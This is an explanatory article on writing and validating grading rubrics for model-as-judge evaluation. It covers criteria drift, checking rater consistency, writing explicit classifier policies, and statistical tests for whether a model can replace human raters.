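The original guidelines for rating a story's complexity described level 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The revised description adds that those elements are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". A new instruction tells graders to treat a story as more complex if it attempts several layers of ideas, even if it doesn't fully realise them. Raters might share a rule like this without anyone writing it down.

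The revised guidelines significantly improved agreement between models and people, and among models from different companies. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not test whether the guidelines helped human raters, so their results support using the method for a model's version of a rubric more than for one that models and people share.

A matching rating also doesn't prove that the reasoning matches. On a five-level scale, a model that guessed at random would hit the human rating at least once in ten attempts

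$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 89\%$$

of the time. The method would then keep an explanation that had nothing to do with the rater's thinking.

In the rice example, the raters might have passed "throw it away" because it protects the user or because they like short answers. Both explanations fit the labels. To tell them apart, the author could look at how the raters graded long answers that included the same instruction. An inferred convention is a guess until somebody checks it this way or asks a few raters.

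### Standards that change during grading

The author now has to decide what the criterion means, and reading the answers may change her mind. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They observed nine people with coding experience using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and selects automatic checks that match the user's grades. The participants evaluated a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

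Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

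The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they could work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this. The criteria changed in response to the outputs, so a new model that produces different kinds of outputs could change them again.

Drift may mean that a rubric's author has learned something, or only that she has got used to what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts, lay users and a language model, and asks how far these changes were just responses to the particular outputs they saw. The proper-noun rule could be an example of either. Relaxing it was an improvement if the people who use the extracted names can tolerate a few common nouns; otherwise, the participants lowered their standard to suit a mediocre model.

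Drift causes extra trouble when human raters and a model share a rubric, because the raters may move to a different standard while the model still receives the same text. To detect this, a developer can mix some early answers into later batches to be scored again, without labeling them as repeats.

Suppose a rater regrades 40 answers and changes nine verdicts. If five change from fail to pass and four from pass to fail, she is somewhat inconsistent, but there is no sign that her standard has changed. If eight change from fail to pass and one changes the other way, she has probably become more lenient. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

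Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the data a week later. It recommends 30 to 50 samples, so the expert would relabel only three to five, too few to reveal anything but a large change in their labeling.

If the standard changes, the author should date the new version and have the earlier answers regraded. Otherwise, the human labels will mix two standards, and no model could match both.

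### Rewriting the criterion

In the rice example, the author decides that a warning must mention illness, so "be careful" fails. She accepts the raters' convention about "throw it away", because a user who follows that advice will be safe. The new criterion is:

> The response tells the user that rice left out overnight could make them ill, or tells them to throw it away. A general caution, such as "be careful with old rice", does not count.

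An automated check might flag the "or" as non-atomic. The author can dismiss the flag, because either statement is enough.

Advice on writing safety policies for models also favours explicit rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that read a developer's own policy each time they classify a message. The developer can therefore change a rule without retraining, but has to write any convention the model should follow into the policy. OpenAI says that even experienced teams often struggle to write precise rules, because the work requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. It has released policies on teenagers' safety that developers can use directly as prompts.

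*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an unofficial summary of how to write policies for the models of that name, recommends 400 to 600 tokens, four to six labelled examples and a way to escalate unclear cases. It also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". With a rule like "usually fail answers that recommend reheating", each reader has to invent the exceptions. The rubric's author could instead write, "Fail answers that recommend reheating, unless they say the rice was in the fridge overnight."

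The rice rubric would easily fit within the recommended length, but Google's 170 pages of guidelines for search raters would not. A project with guidelines that long would need several short policies or a separate version for the model.

Even a well-written policy needs testing. OpenAI reports that on an internal test of accuracy across several policies, the larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%.

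### Retesting with fresh answers and new readers

The retest needs answers that nobody has discussed. In the invented example, the two raters agree with each other on 95% of 60 new answers, and the model agrees with one rater on 93% and with the other on 92%. The raters' agreement rose from 85%, but with samples this small, the rise could be chance. The new answers may also have been easier, which the author could check by having other raters grade them with the old criterion.

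Chrome for Developers recommends an even smaller final test of 15 to 20 fresh samples. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The guide also says to keep revising the rubric until the experts reach a kappa of at least 0.61. Even careful experts may not reach that kappa on a criterion that nearly every answer passes.

Some of the raters in the retest should also be new, because the original two may apply what they remember from the discussion instead of what the author wrote. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested whether outsiders could apply its rubric, which identifies advice that comforts people without helping them. A chatbot might, for example, tell someone who has just lost their job to take time and lean on friends, but not mention unemployment benefits.

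The rubric tells raters to score "displacement" by mentally deleting every purely supportive sentence and deciding whether what remains is still a complete reply. If it is noticeably thin, the response scores 2 out of 3, and if almost nothing is left, it scores 3. Raters also score how well the response advances the user's goal and whether it recognises hard limits, such as a deadline the user has already missed.

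Two outside raters, hired through the website Prolific, scored 191 responses that the authors had already scored. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, graded them too. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa:

| Scale | Between the authors | Outside raters and authors | Outside raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the goal | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Recognises hard limits | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
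| Displacement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The outside raters agreed with the authors about as closely as the authors agreed with each other, which is strong evidence that people who had not helped write the rubric could apply it. But the models agreed much less with the same raters, so a successful test with new people can't replace a test with the model.

The reason for the gap is unclear. The outside raters hadn't helped develop the rubric, so private conventions among the authors are unlikely to explain it. People may share ideas about comfort and help that the rubric doesn't state, or these models, which are no longer current, may have applied the rubric badly.

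### When can a model replace a person?

After the retest, the developer may want the model to take over some of the grading. A minimum kappa is a crude way to decide whether it should, because a reasonable minimum depends on how well people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the model directly with individual people.

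At least three people grade a shared set of about 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both. If $\rho_f$ is the model's success rate and $\rho_h$ is the person's, the model beats that person when the data show, with statistical confidence, that

$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

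Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when comparing the model with experts, 0.15 with skilled annotators and 0.1 with crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after correction for multiple comparisons.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the others 12 times, the left-out rater is closer 18 times, and they tie 70 times. The model's success rate is 0.82 and the rater's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model beats the rater, but with an allowance of 0.1, the evidence is too weak to show that it does. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than a person, so the developer should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

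Calderon and colleagues tested six models, now several generations old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. For instance, every model they tested on images of skin lesions passed on criteria about colour but struggled with criteria about shape. A developer should therefore run the test on each criterion and keep human raters for the ones the model fails.

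The test requires the same people to grade all the items, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's and recalculates agreement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) by at most a tenth. If people alone have an alpha of 0.60, the alpha with the model included must be reliably above 0.56.

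About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Some of that increase may be luck, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass.

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level the raters share little judgment for the model to preserve. Both tests use human labels as the target, so before running either one, the developer should check that the raters have adopted the rubric's final wording.

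A model can also pass the test while regularly disagreeing with a minority of raters. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when a project needs to represent several.
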